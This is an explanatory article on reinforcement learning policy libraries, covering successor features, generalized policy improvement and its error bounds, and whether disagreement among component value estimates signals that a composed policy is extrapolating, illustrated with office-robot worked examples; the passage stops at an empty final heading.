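# Disagreement among component value estimates as a sign that a composed policy is extrapolating

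## How a policy library is combined, and three ways the result can extrapolate

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and training is the search for a policy that collects a lot of reward over time. This search is slow and usually starts from scratch when the reward changes. A robot that has learned to fetch coffee has also learned a good deal about corridors, doors and lifts, but there is no obvious way to extract that knowledge from its policy and use it to deliver mail.

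One response to this problem is a policy library, a set of policies that engineers train once, freeze, and combine for each new task without further training. The system estimates each component policy's value, meaning how much reward it would earn on the new task, and then acts on these estimates. Nobody has trained the resulting composed policy, and in most cases nobody has tested it. It may do well, but its value estimates may also have no support in the data, or the task may suit none of the components, and both failures can look like ordinary operation from outside. Since the system already produces several value estimates for every decision, it is natural to treat strong disagreement among them as a warning. Whether that is sound depends on how the policies are combined and what can go wrong.

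### Q-values, features and task vectors

The basic quantity is the Q-value: the expected discounted reward from taking an action a in a state s and then following a given policy. Written out,

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps, E stands for the average over everything that chance decides, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10, and in general to 1/(1−γ). Errors pile up in the same way as rewards do, so this factor will come back.

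A Q-value belongs to one policy and one reward. Change the reward and someone has to estimate it afresh. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by splitting the reward in two. Features, φ, are measurements of what happened in a step, such as whether the robot handed over a coffee. The task vector, w, holds the worth of each feature on the task at hand. The reward is their dot product, which means that one multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

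r = φ · w

The same split carries over to the long run. The successor features of a policy, ψ, are the expected discounted sum of each feature under that policy:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₁ + γ·φ₂ + γ²·φ₃ + … ]

with φ₁, φ₂ and so on the features of successive steps. Since w stays the same throughout, it comes out of the sum, and

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Once a system has ψ for a policy, it can compute that policy's value on any new task with a few multiplications. Barreto and colleagues compare this to a factory whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods change, where ψ corresponds to the quantities produced and w to the prices. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) uses a kitchen as its example. The successor features for opening the fridge predict an apple and milk, and those for opening a drawer predict a fork and a knife, so a task that puts its weight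 on milk gives the fridge policy the higher value.

A neural network, or several trained independently, usually estimates ψ from experience. If w isn't supplied, the system fits it to observed rewards by regression. Either estimate can be wrong. The method also assumes that the environment behaves as it did in training and that only the reward has changed.

### The GPI rule and an office robot

Take a library of policies π₁, π₂, …, πₙ and a new task w. The system first prices every component on the new task, Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) is the rule that then picks the action whose highest Q-value across all component policies is largest:

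π_GPI(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The system applies the rule separately in every state, so it can follow one component down the corridor and another from the lift onwards. It can also pick an action that none of the components would have taken, because each Qᵢ covers every available action. This is how a composed policy can outperform each of its components.

An office robot with two features, coffee delivered and mail delivered, illustrates the arithmetic. The example covers one state, where the robot can take action a or action b. The successor features already account for whatever happens afterwards in other rooms. The library holds three policies. π1 is optimal for w = (1, 0), where only coffee counts, and π2 is optimal for w = (0, 1), where only mail counts. π3 copies a person's demonstrations and has no associated reward function. All the successor features are exact.

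| Policy | Origin | ψ on a | ψ on b | Q for w = (1, 0) | Q for w = (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π1 | optimal for (1, 0) | (8, 1) | (6, 1) | a: 8, b: 6 | a: 4.5, b: 3.5 |
| π2 | optimal for (0, 1) | (1, 5) | (1, 7) | a: 1, b: 1 | a: 3, b: 4 |
| π3 | demonstrations | (4, 4) | (3, 5) | a: 4, b: 3 | a: 4, b: 4 |
| Highest | | | | a: 8, b: 6 | a: 4.5, b: 4 |

For w = (1, 0), the highest value on a is 8 and the highest on b is 6, both from π1, so the rule picks a. For w = (0.5, 0.5), where coffee and mail count equally, π1 gives 8 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5 on a. The highest value on b is 4, from both π2 and π3, so the rule picks a again, but by a margin of only 0.5. The 4.5 is the value of taking a and then following π1 from then on. The composed policy can switch components later, so its true value may be higher.

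### Two guarantees

How good is the composed policy? Barreto and colleagues proved two results about it. For the first, suppose that every estimate lies within ε of the true Q-value, for all states, all actions and all components. Then

Q_GPI(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1−γ)

where the Q's are now true values. If the estimates are exact, ε is zero and the composed policy is at least as good as the best component, everywhere. The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. In the first state the rule picks an action whose best component value is no lower than what any component would get by carrying on as usual, and in the next state it does the same again, from a position that is already no worse. Errors get in because the rule can mistake a worse action for a better one. If the estimate for the better action is ε too low and the estimate for the other is ε too high, the mistake costs up to 2ε,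 and a policy that makes such a mistake at every step loses about 2ε/(1−γ) in total. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 the penalty is 2. With γ = 0.99 it is 20, for the same quality of estimate.

This guarantee does not depend on where the components come from, so it also covers π3. (In their 2024 review, Carvalho and colleagues add the condition that the new task vector be a linear combination of the training ones, but the original theorem needs only the ε.) However, the guarantee compares the composed policy only with its components, and being as good as the best of them is of little use if they are all bad at the new task.

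The second result compares the composed policy with the best possible one. It assumes that the components are optimal policies for training tasks w₁, w₂, …, wₙ:

Q_opt(s, a) − Q_GPI(s, a) ≤ 2/(1−γ) · ( φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

Here φ_max is the maximum length of a feature vector, and minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new task vector to the nearest training task. Moving from wⱼ to w changes each step's reward by at most φ_max times the distance, and the discounted total by at most 1/(1−γ) times that. The bound counts this change twice because the old policy may earn less on the new task than on its own task, and the optimal value may be higher on the new task. π3 has no training task, so it cannot reduce the minimum distance, but errors in its estimates still count towards ε because the GPI rule includes π3 in its maximum.

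This bound is of limited use for the robot because it can far exceed the real loss. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot makes at most one delivery per step, so that φ_max = 1. For w = (1, 0), the distance is zero and the composed policy is optimal. For w = (0.5, 0.5), the distance to either training task is about 0.71, so the bound allows a loss of about 14. But with at most one delivery per step, each worth 0.5, no policy can earn more than 5 in total. The composed policy is guaranteed at least 4.5, so its real loss is at most 0.5.

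The distance also depends on the scale of the rewards, although optimal policies do not. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) uses this invariance to consider only weights that sum to one. Without that restriction, the task w = (2, 0) calls for the same behaviour as w = (1, 0) but lies at distance 1 from it, and the bound rises from 0 to 20. The distance depends on the choice of features too. In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, a simulated arm had to reach 12 targets after training on 4 of them, with one feature per target and a task vector that had a 1 for the current target and 0 elsewhere. In those coordinates every untrained target is equally far (√2) from every trained one, regardless of its position in space. The arm still improved on the untrained targets as training went on.

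Neither bound contains a term for disagreement among the estimates. The ε is the distance between an estimate and the true value. On the coffee task, the three components are worth 8, 1 and 4 on action a, so the estimates differ widely, but ε is zero because all three are correct. The newest extension, *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026), generalises the second bound to environments whose dynamics have changed since training. It adds terms for the size of the change but none for disagreement. Disagreement can therefore work as a warning only indirectly, by increasing when something that causes loss increases.

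### Three kinds of extrapolation

A composed policy extrapolates when it relies on estimates or behaviours that its training does not support. This can happen because the data, the training tasks or the features are too limited.

Extrapolation beyond the data occurs when the GPI rule needs values for states and actions that the training data barely cover. The resulting error is the ε in the bounds. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe how, when a system learns from a fixed dataset, the policy being trained selects actions that the dataset does not contain, and the predictions for those actions are wrong. Composition adds to the problem because a policy that switches between components can end up in states that none of them reaches alone, such as being halfway through the coffee round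 with a tray full of mail. The rule also takes a maximum, so an estimate that is far too high determines the choice, while one that is far too low is ignored. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more of it, is called epistemic uncertainty.

A change in the environment has a similar effect. If a wet floor halves the robot's speed, its successor features predict deliveries that will not happen. One term in the bound of Nikulski and colleagues stays small if at least one library task has dynamics close to the new ones, but another stays small only if all of them do, because any component can determine the action.

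Value estimates can be far off in size and still rank the best action first, though. In the grid-world tests of Nikulski and colleagues, a version of their method trained on varying dynamics but a fixed reward had the largest average value error of the four methods, 0.263, and still matched the optimal action in 91.3% of states. A version trained on fixed dynamics but a varying reward had a smaller error, 0.186, but matched the optimal action in only 86.8% of states.

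Extrapolation beyond the training tasks can happen even with perfect estimates. For example, suppose w = (−1, −1) because a meeting is under way and every delivery is a nuisance. The three components are worth −9, −6 and −8 on action a, and −7, −8 and −8 on b, so the rule picks a, whose highest value is −6. All six values are exact, but every policy in the library delivers things, and a robot that delivered nothing would earn 0. More data about these three policies would not change that, but adding a fourth policy that delivers nothing would.

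*State2vec* (2019) claims that the composed policy will be far from optimal if all previous tasks differ significantly from the new one. This claim is stronger than the second bound supports, because an upper limit on a loss does not show that the loss occurs. Even the robot in the meeting may avoid the penalty. If later states offer a "wait" action, waiting one step before resuming the mail round postpones the nuisance, and discounting makes a postponed penalty smaller, so the rule can choose to wait again at every step.

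Coverage matters more than distance from the training tasks. Alegre and colleagues proved that if the library's successor features form a convex coverage set, meaning that the library contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the features, then the GPI policy is optimal on every such task, however far it lies from the training tasks. An incomplete library can be enough in practice. In a small treasure-hunting grid world, GPI over three trained policies recovered the whole coverage set. The theorem applies to weights that are non-negative and sum to one, so it does not apply to w = (−1, −1). Such cases are harder to notice in systems that learn their task vectors. Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues (2023) point out in *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* that when a neural network turns a task description into w, nothing guarantees that the result is a linear combination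 of the training vectors.

In extrapolation beyond the features, no task vector w can express the intended reward. Suppose the people in the office want their coffee delivered without spills, but the robot has no feature for spilling. The system fits the closest w it can, and the composed policy may be optimal for that w. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) calls the choice of features a critical bottleneck for this reason. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) includes a separate term in its loss bound for the mismatch between the intended reward and the nearest expressible one.

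Even when the features are adequate, the weights or the library can also prevent the intended behaviour. A fixed w cannot express preferences that change from state to state, such as approaching an object at one time and avoiding it at another, so Carvalho and colleagues' 2023 system generates a new weight vector in every state. The library is a limit because each Qᵢ is the value of taking any one action and then following πᵢ. If a detour earns reward only after several consecutive steps, and every component policy would undo each of them, none of the component values reflect that reward, and nothing in the GPI rule favours starting the detour.

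Behavioural foundation models use the same linear formula to value a continuum of policies instead of a short list. In the design that Jajoo and colleagues describe, a vector z stands both for a task and for the policy π_z meant to solve it, and a single network outputs ψ(s, a, z), so that the value is ψ(s, a, z) · z. Given samples of a new reward, the system finds z by linear regression and runs π_z immediately. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), if the reward lies in the span of the features, the regression recovers it exactly and the retrieved policy is optimal. That presumably holds only as far as training has succeeded for that z. Since every task has a policy labelled with its z, the distance to the nearest training task is much less informative, and an unusual task is another input on which the network may have had too little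 training. These models usually learn their features as well, and the features can deteriorate. When Jajoo and colleagues trained features only to predict the next state in the network's internal representation, the features of different states became more similar during training, and the set of rewards that the model could express shrank.

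## Spread among the component policies' values

The simplest way to measure disagreement is to price every component policy on the user's task and take the standard deviation of the results. For one state and one action, with m standing for the average of the n component values, the between-policy spread is

spread(s, a) = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − m)² )

The formula divides by n rather than n − 1 because the library is the whole population of component policies, not a sample. The calculation adds little work because the GPI rule already uses all the Qᵢ. The result does not measure uncertainty. In most of machine learning, a spread among predictions means that some of them are wrong, but the Qᵢ can differ even when all of them are correct, as the office robot example shows.

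### Why exact values differ

On the coffee task, where w = (1, 0), the three component policies have values of 8, 1 and 4 for action a. Their average is 4.33 and their spread is 2.87. All three values are exact, and the composed policy is optimal.

On the mixed task, w = (0.5, 0.5), the values on a are 4.5, 3 and 4, and the spread is only 0.62. But suppose there is a policy nobody has trained that starts with action b and has successor features (5.5, 6.5). This assumes the robot can hand over coffee and mail in the same step, since the earlier limit of one delivery per step would cap the total at 5. This policy would earn 6.0, whereas the composed policy earns 4.5, a quarter less, if it takes a and keeps following π1.

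| Task | Values on a (π1, π2, π3) | Spread | Loss if the robot keeps following the highest-valued component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, (1, 0) | 8, 1, 4 | 2.87 | 0 |
| Mixed, (0.5, 0.5) | 4.5, 3, 4 | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| Meeting, (−1, −1) | −9, −6, −8 | 1.25 | 6 |

The spread is largest on the one task where nothing is wrong, partly because each Qᵢ is the value of following a different policy after action a, and these values need not be equal. If a library had zero spread on every possible task, its policies would all have identical successor features, and all but one would be redundant.

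The low spread on the mixed task has a specific cause too. Since each value is a dot product with w, the squared spread depends only on w and on how the successor features vary across the library:

spread² = w_c² · V_c + w_m² · V_m + 2 · w_c · w_m · C

Here w_c and w_m are the weights on coffee and mail, V_c and V_m are the variances of the two successor features across the components, and C is their covariance, which is negative if the policies that deliver more coffee deliver less mail. On action a, V_c = 8.22, V_m = 2.89 and C = −4.78. The coffee task leaves only the first term, 8.22. On the mixed task, the negative covariance term cancels most of the two variance terms, giving 2.06 + 0.72 − 2.39 = 0.39, whose square root is 0.62. The values are close together on the mixed task because the components that deliver more coffee deliver less mail, and the library has no policy that delivers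 plenty of both.

Differences between components are also the reason for having a library. Barreto and colleagues, who introduced successor features, point out that the composed policy is strictly better than every component if no single component has the highest value in every state. If one component does, GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement on that component and the others contribute nothing.

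Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, worked out what an ideal library looks like under fairly strict assumptions. The environment must be deterministic, and the agent must be able to collect each feature without touching the others. They train one policy per feature, with a positive weight on that feature and negative weights on the rest. Each policy's successor features are then zero except on its own feature, and GPI over these policies collects the highest possible total reward on every task. (The total is undiscounted, so the theorem does not distinguish a fast policy from a slow one.)

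One such policy might collect 5 red items and another 5 green ones. If red is worth 1 and green −1, the policies are worth 5 and −5, with a spread of 5. If both colours are worth 1, each policy is worth 5 and the spread is zero. The composed policy earns the maximum possible reward in both cases. Adding a third policy that collects all 10 items raises the spread on the second task from zero to 2.36 without improving the composed policy's result.

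### Variance between policies and variance within them

Estimation error can add to the spread, of course. To separate it from real differences, suppose that engineers train K independent estimators for each of the n components. Let qᵢₖ be the k-th estimate of component i's value, mᵢ the average of that component's estimates and m the average of all of them. Each estimate's distance from the overall average then breaks into two steps:

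qᵢₖ − m = (qᵢₖ − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m)

Squaring this gives the two squares and a cross term, 2 · (qᵢₖ − mᵢ) · (mᵢ − m). For a given component, mᵢ − m is a constant and the deviations qᵢₖ − mᵢ add up to zero, so the cross term disappears from the average. What remains is

total variance = (1/n) Σᵢ (mᵢ − m)² + (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ (qᵢₖ − mᵢ)² is the variance of component i's own estimates. The sum over (mᵢ − m)² is the variance between policies, and the average of the vᵢ is the variance within policies.

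Suppose the robot has two estimators per component. The numbers below are chosen so that their averages equal the true values.

| Task, action a | Estimates for π1 | Estimates for π2 | Estimates for π3 | Variance between policies | Variance within policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 7.9 and 8.1 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 3.9 and 4.1 | 8.22 | 0.01 |
| Mixed | 2.5 and 6.5 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 and 4.5 | 0.39 | 1.50 |

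The total variance is more than four times as high on the coffee task (8.23 against 1.89), but the estimates for the mixed task are much worse. π1 has only one true value on the mixed task, so estimates of 2.5 and 6.5 cannot both be right, and at least one must be off by 2 or more. The 8 and the 1 on the coffee task can both be right because they are estimates for different policies. Only the variance within policies is therefore evidence of estimation error, and this evidence is limited because estimators can also agree on a wrong value.

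The same formula is common in work on uncertainty, but with the opposite reading. *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), which deals with predictions in the earth sciences, states it as the law of total variance,

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

and describes the variance of the averages, Var(E[Y|X]), as the epistemic part. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) gives the same interpretation: the shift of the average prediction from model to model is epistemic, and the average variance within each model is aleatoric, meaning chance in the outcome itself that more data would not remove. In those settings X is the model, and all the models predict the same quantity. In a policy library, X is the policy, and each policy has its own value to predict. Three thermometers in one room should agree, but three thermometers in three different rooms need not. Anyone who applies the usual labels to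 a library without changing them will therefore report ordinary differences between policies as epistemic uncertainty.

The within-policy part corresponds to epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses an ensemble of agents that each predict a whole distribution of returns. It treats the variance of their predictions across the ensemble as the part that learning can reduce, and the variance of the averaged distribution as the part that learning cannot reduce. Successor features are expectations, so the second variance does not appear in the split above unless the estimators also predict distributions.

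Most libraries have only one estimate per component, so the spread cannot be split into true differences between policies and estimation error. If the errors are independent with variance σ², the expected squared spread is the true variance between policies plus (1 − 1/n) · σ². With three components and σ = 1, errors raise the spread on the coffee task only slightly, from 2.87 to about 2.98. On the mixed task they raise it from 0.62 to about 1.03, but a reader cannot tell from the 1.03 alone how much of it is error. Averaging K estimates per component divides the error term by K, so the variance between the averages still contains a little noise.

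### Harmless differences, and what it costs to remove them

If extra estimators take too much compute, one could try to remove the harmless differences from the spread and treat the remainder as a warning of extrapolation. Corrections exist for the most common causes of these differences, but all of them discard some information.

Without successor features, the spread can depend on the scale of each task's rewards. Ordinary value networks estimate each policy's value on the task it was trained for. On action a, π1 is worth 8 on its coffee task and π2 is worth 5 on its mail task. If the mail task counted its rewards in cents, π2 would be worth 500, and the spread between the two would be 246 instead of 1.5. π3 has no training task, so it would have no value to include. Successor features correct this by evaluating every policy on the same task vector, but the resulting values no longer show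 how well each policy does its own task. A value of 1 on the coffee task would be expected from either an excellent mail policy or a broken one.

Comparing policies' values under the same reward weights also assumes that their successor features were learned under the same dynamics. If π1's successor features come from a dry floor and π2's from a wet one, the difference between their values reflects the floors as well as the policies. Nikulski and colleagues learn predictions that a system can query for new dynamics, but when the reference and target dynamics differ, the result follows the target dynamics only for the first step.

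Even when the components share a task vector, its length is arbitrary, and doubling it doubles the spread. Alver and Precup keep all their task vectors at length one, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The spread can instead be divided by the highest component value, which gives 0.36 on the coffee task and 0.14 on the mixed one. Both kinds of normalisation hide the absolute level of the values. If the robot's values were 0.08, 0.01 and 0.04, the ratio would still be 0.36, even though every component would deliver very little coffee. The ratio also depends on where zero lies, and it becomes meaningless when the values are near zero. A bonus of 1 per step for staying switched on adds 10 to every value at γ = 0.9 and changes no decision, but it lowers the ratio on the coffee task from 0.36 to 0.16.

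When the components share a task and a scale, the spread in their values mostly reflects how good each of them is at that task. If the library gains a fourth policy that stands still and has value 0 for both actions, the spread for action a on the mixed task rises from 0.62 to 1.75. The highest values do not change, so the composed policy behaves exactly as before.

A possible correction is to compare the components' preferred actions instead of their values, where a component's preferred action is the one with its highest Q-value on the new task. On the coffee task, π1 and π3 prefer a and π2 is indifferent, so there is no conflict. On the mixed task, π1 prefers a, π2 prefers b, and π3 is indifferent. In this example, the comparison correctly flags only the mixed task, and the policy that stands still does not affect the result. However, the comparison ignores the size of each preference,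 so a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 5. The preferences also need to come from the new task's Q-values, because the action a component would actually take reflects its old task.

The components' values can differ because the components take different but equally good routes. Suppose the mail room is five steps away by either the left or the right corridor, with a reward of 10 on arrival and γ = 0.9. One component always goes left and the other always goes right, so each is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 on its own route. If the robot steps left and then follows the component that goes right, it has to turn back, arrives two steps late and earns 5.31. The values of the action "left" are therefore 6.56 and 5.31, with a spread of 0.62. The spread is the same on the mixed task, where the composed policy loses 1.5, but here it loses nothing.

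Comparing preferred actions corrects for unequal skill, but it makes the problem with equal routes worse, because the two components now disagree completely. Comparing each component's value for its own preferred action brings the spread to zero, since both values are 6.56. However, this doesn't correct for unequal skill, and on the coffee task it again gives 8, 1 and 4. It also no longer shows which action the components value differently. Each correction therefore fails in the case the other handles, and with only one estimate per component there is no obvious way to tell which case applies.

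Routes can also differ a lot without any spread in the values. On action b of the mixed task, π2 and π3 are both worth 4, although their successor features are (1, 7) and (3, 5). Weighting the features by w removes this difference, which is harmless as long as w is right, but not if coffee turns out to matter more than w implies.

### What a low maximum means

The component values are more informative about whether any policy in the library can do the task. If the highest value is low, probably none can, because all the others are at least as low. The spread indicates only whether the choice of component matters, since a wide spread means that some components perform far worse than others. A low spread alone is ambiguous because it occurs whether the components are all poor or all excellent.

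Whether a value is low depends on the best value achievable on the task. A value of −6 is poor in the meeting example, where a robot that stayed put would earn 0, but it may be the best possible result on a task with unavoidable penalties. In *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, Nemecek and Parr (2021) derived bounds on how well an optimal policy could do on a new task and used them to decide whether an agent should rely on its stored policies or learn a new one.

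A simple bound of this type is easy to derive when the new task vector is a sum of training vectors with non-negative weights, w = α₁·w₁ + α₂·w₂ + … Any policy's value on w is the same weighted sum of its values on the training tasks, and on each training task it can earn at most the optimum. Hence

Q_opt(s, a; w) ≤ α₁ · Q_opt(s, a; w₁) + α₂ · Q_opt(s, a; w₂) + …

The mixed task is half the coffee task plus half the mail task. The optimal values on action a are 8 for coffee and 5 for mail, so the ceiling is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. On action b it is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 7, also 6.5. The highest component value is 4.5, so it may fall short of the optimal value by up to 2.0, and the untrained policy worth 6.0 accounts for 1.5 of that. On the coffee task the ceiling is 8 and π1 reaches it. Comparing the highest component value with the ceiling therefore distinguishes the two tasks correctly, while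 the spread ranks them in the wrong order. A shortfall does not prove that a better policy exists, because one policy may be unable to approach both optima at once. Any errors in the successor features also affect the ceiling, and the components must be optimal for their training tasks.

In their 2018 paper on transfer in deep reinforcement learning, Barreto and colleagues describe a library in which low values from every policy would correctly indicate that the composed policy is poor. The training tasks originally give positive rewards for picking up objects, and all those rewards are then made negative. The new task vectors span the same space of rewards as the old ones, so the features are no worse. But standing still is now optimal on every training task, so the library contains only policies that stand still. On a task with positive rewards, all of these policies have zero value, except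 in states where a single action picks up an object. The highest value and the spread are therefore both close to zero, and the composed policy is useless even if the estimates are perfect.

### Experiments with different base tasks

That case was a thought experiment, but Barreto and colleagues also trained libraries of policies on different sets of training tasks, which they call base tasks. The agent moved through a three-dimensional room and saw it only through first-person images. The room held five objects of each of four types (televisions, balls, hats and balloons), and a task consisted of four numbers, one reward for each type. Nine test tasks covered positive rewards, negative rewards and mixtures of the two.

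The reference library had one base task per object type, with a reward of 1 for that type and 0 for the others. A second library used the tasks (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). It could only express rewards that are equal for hats and balloons, and the experimenters deliberately tested it on tasks where the two differed. Transfer suffered in some cases, but the overall effect was not strong. A third library gave a reward of 1 for one type and −0.1 for each of the others. It could again express every task, but its policies had learned to avoid the wrong objects. All three libraries transferred satisfactorily, but performance on a given test task could vary significantly between them. Since the first and third libraries can express exactly the same rewards, the differences between those two must come from the policies' behaviour (or from how well training went) rather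 than from the features.

The reference library, trained only on positive rewards, also did well on tasks with negative rewards, in some cases considerably better than agents that learned the test task directly. When the agent could add a policy trained on the test task itself, GPI chose this policy more and more often on tasks with negative rewards, and the agent eventually outperformed the fixed library. On tasks with only positive rewards, GPI soon went back to the original components, and the added policy made almost no difference. Barreto and colleagues measured reward rather than spread, so their experiments don't test whether spread works as a warning. They show that how well the agent transfers depends on which behaviours are in the library, but the spread includes no value estimates for missing behaviours.

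Alver and Precup found a sharper contrast in a 10 × 10 grid with two types of items. A library of policies each trained to collect one type, with zero reward for the other, failed on tasks where one type was good and the other bad. Earlier work had used this kind of library by default. Two policies that had each learned to collect one type and avoid the other did well on all 17 test tasks, and adding up to three more policies did not change how many tasks the library covered.

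*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) adds a learned policy that chooses a new task vector in each state, and selects components by how much they help that policy. The method needs significantly fewer components than earlier methods to behave optimally on new tasks, and its advantage over GPI-based approaches grows with the number of reward features. Changing the library also changes the spread, so an alarm threshold set for one library has no clear meaning for another, even if both perform equally well.

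## Disagreement when component values are averaged

The GPI rule picks the action with the highest component value. Other composition rules add or average the component values. Under those rules, disagreement between the policies does cause error, even when every estimate is exact.

These rules suit tasks that combine several goals. Suppose the new reward is a weighted average of two training rewards, r = b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₂, with b between 0 and 1. Each component contributes the optimal value for its own training task, Q₁* or Q₂*, and the rule acts on

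Q_avg(s, a) = b · Q₁*(s, a) + (1 − b) · Q₂*(s, a)

On the office robot's mixed task, averaging the component values gives 6.5 for both actions. The previous section used 6.5 as an upper bound on what any policy could earn, but the averaging rule uses it as the actual value.

The ceiling is too high because Q₁* assumes that component 1 will choose every action from the next step on, and Q₂* assumes the same of component 2, although there is only one robot. In the next state s′, the two assumptions together amount to the left side of

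b · max Q₁*(s′, a′) + (1 − b) · max Q₂*(s′, a′) ≥ max [ b · Q₁*(s′, a′) + (1 − b) · Q₂*(s′, a′) ]

where each maximum runs over the actions a′. On the left each component picks its own action, while on the right they have to share one. The two sides are equal only if some action is best for both.

Averaging values that all refer to the new task does not have this bias, because the average can never exceed the highest component value. In the mixed task, taking action a is worth 4.5 if the robot then follows π1 and 3 if it then follows π2. The average, 3.75, is the return the robot would expect if it took a, chose one of the two policies by a coin toss and followed that policy from then on.

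### Q-decomposition and conflicting advisors

Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars studied the problem in 2003 for a design they called Q-decomposition. Several subagents each learn from their own reward function and pass their Q-values to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. Q-learning values each action as if the learner will take its own best action at every later step, so subagents that use it produce behaviour that is suboptimal in general. Sarsa evaluates the actions the agent actually takes, so with Sarsa every subagent's values refer to the arbitrator's policy and the system reaches the optimum for the whole task.

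*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls the subagents advisors and shows that conflicts between them can trap the agent. In the paper's simplest example, the agent can reach goal 1, reach goal 2 or stay put, and reaching either goal ends the episode. With a reward of 1 per goal and γ = 0.9, going for a goal has a summed value of 1. Staying put has a summed value of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each advisor assumes that the agent will head for that advisor's goal on the next step. On the next step nothing has changed, so the agent stays put forever and earns nothing. This can also happen when the rewards are unequal. The agent gets stuck whenever γ exceeds the larger reward divided by the sum of the two, which is 2/3 for goals worth 2 and 1.

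The same trap can occur in navigation without a "stay" action. Suppose an agent has a fruit one step away to the north, east and west, and a wall to the south. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. At γ = 0.9, the summed value of bumping into the wall is 2.43, against 2.36 for going to any fruit, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. Laroche and colleagues proved that such traps cannot occur in deterministic tasks if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative and γ is at most 1/(number of actions − 1). With four moves, this guarantee requires γ ≤ 1/3, which makes the agent very short-sighted.

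Another test of this used a maze game with fruit to collect and two ghosts to avoid, with one advisor per possible fruit position. At γ = 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. At γ = 0.4, it played almost optimally, but noise in the rewards hid the more distant fruits. A third version kept γ = 0.9 and trained each advisor to predict its own reward under the combined system's policy, much as Sarsa does. It also played almost optimally and handled noise better. A frozen library can't use this remedy, because the combined policy changes with every new task and the components would have to relearn their values each time.

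### The divergence bound

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, derived a limit on the error for entropy-regularised policies. Such policies maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the choice of action is. A temperature α sets the size of the bonus. For α = 1, the optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), and the value of a state is

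V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q*(s, a))

which behaves like a smoothed maximum.

The bound measures disagreement by the Rényi divergence of order ½ between the two policies' action probabilities in a state:

D_½(π₁ ‖ π₂) = −2 · log Σₐ √( π₁(a|s) · π₂(a|s) )

It is zero if the policies are identical, rises as they favour different actions, and is infinite if they have no action in common. For b = ½ and exactly optimal components, Haarnoja and colleagues proved that

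Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C*(s, a)

where Q* is now the optimal value on the combined task, and C* is the function that the following update leaves unchanged:

C(s, a) ← γ · E[ D_½(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′)) + max C(s′, a′) ]

This has the form of an ordinary value update with the divergence in place of the reward. C* is therefore the discounted divergence that an adversary would collect by steering the agent towards the states where the components disagree most. (The proof in the paper's appendix has half the divergence in this update, so the bound as stated holds but is twice as large as it needs to be.)

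A robot with two states shows how it works. At the start it can finish on the spot, which pays 1.7 on both training tasks, or drive to a junction, which pays nothing. At the junction a left turn pays 2 on task 1 and 0 on task 2, a right turn pays 0 on task 1 and 2 on task 2, and either turn ends the episode. The new task pays the average of the two rewards, so each turn is worth 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the values at the start are:

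| Action | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | True optimal value on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish on the spot | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Drive to the junction | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.52 |

At the junction, component 1 turns left with probability 0.88 and component 2 with probability 0.12. The divergence is 0.87, and C* for driving there is 0.9 × 0.87 = 0.78. The actual overestimate is 1.91 − 1.52 = 0.39, exactly half of C*, as expected from the appendix. The error also reverses the ranking of the two actions, so the composed policy drives to the junction 55% of the time, while the optimal policy does so 46% of the time.

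The two components behave identically at the start and assign the same value to every action there. The between-policy spread at the start is therefore zero, even if one evaluates both components on the new task. Only the divergence between their policies in the next state indicates a conflict. The components' own-task values can also move apart without any change in the policies or their divergence. For example, if only one of the two tasks gave the earlier bonus for staying switched on, that task's values would rise by 10.

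### How much the bound is worth

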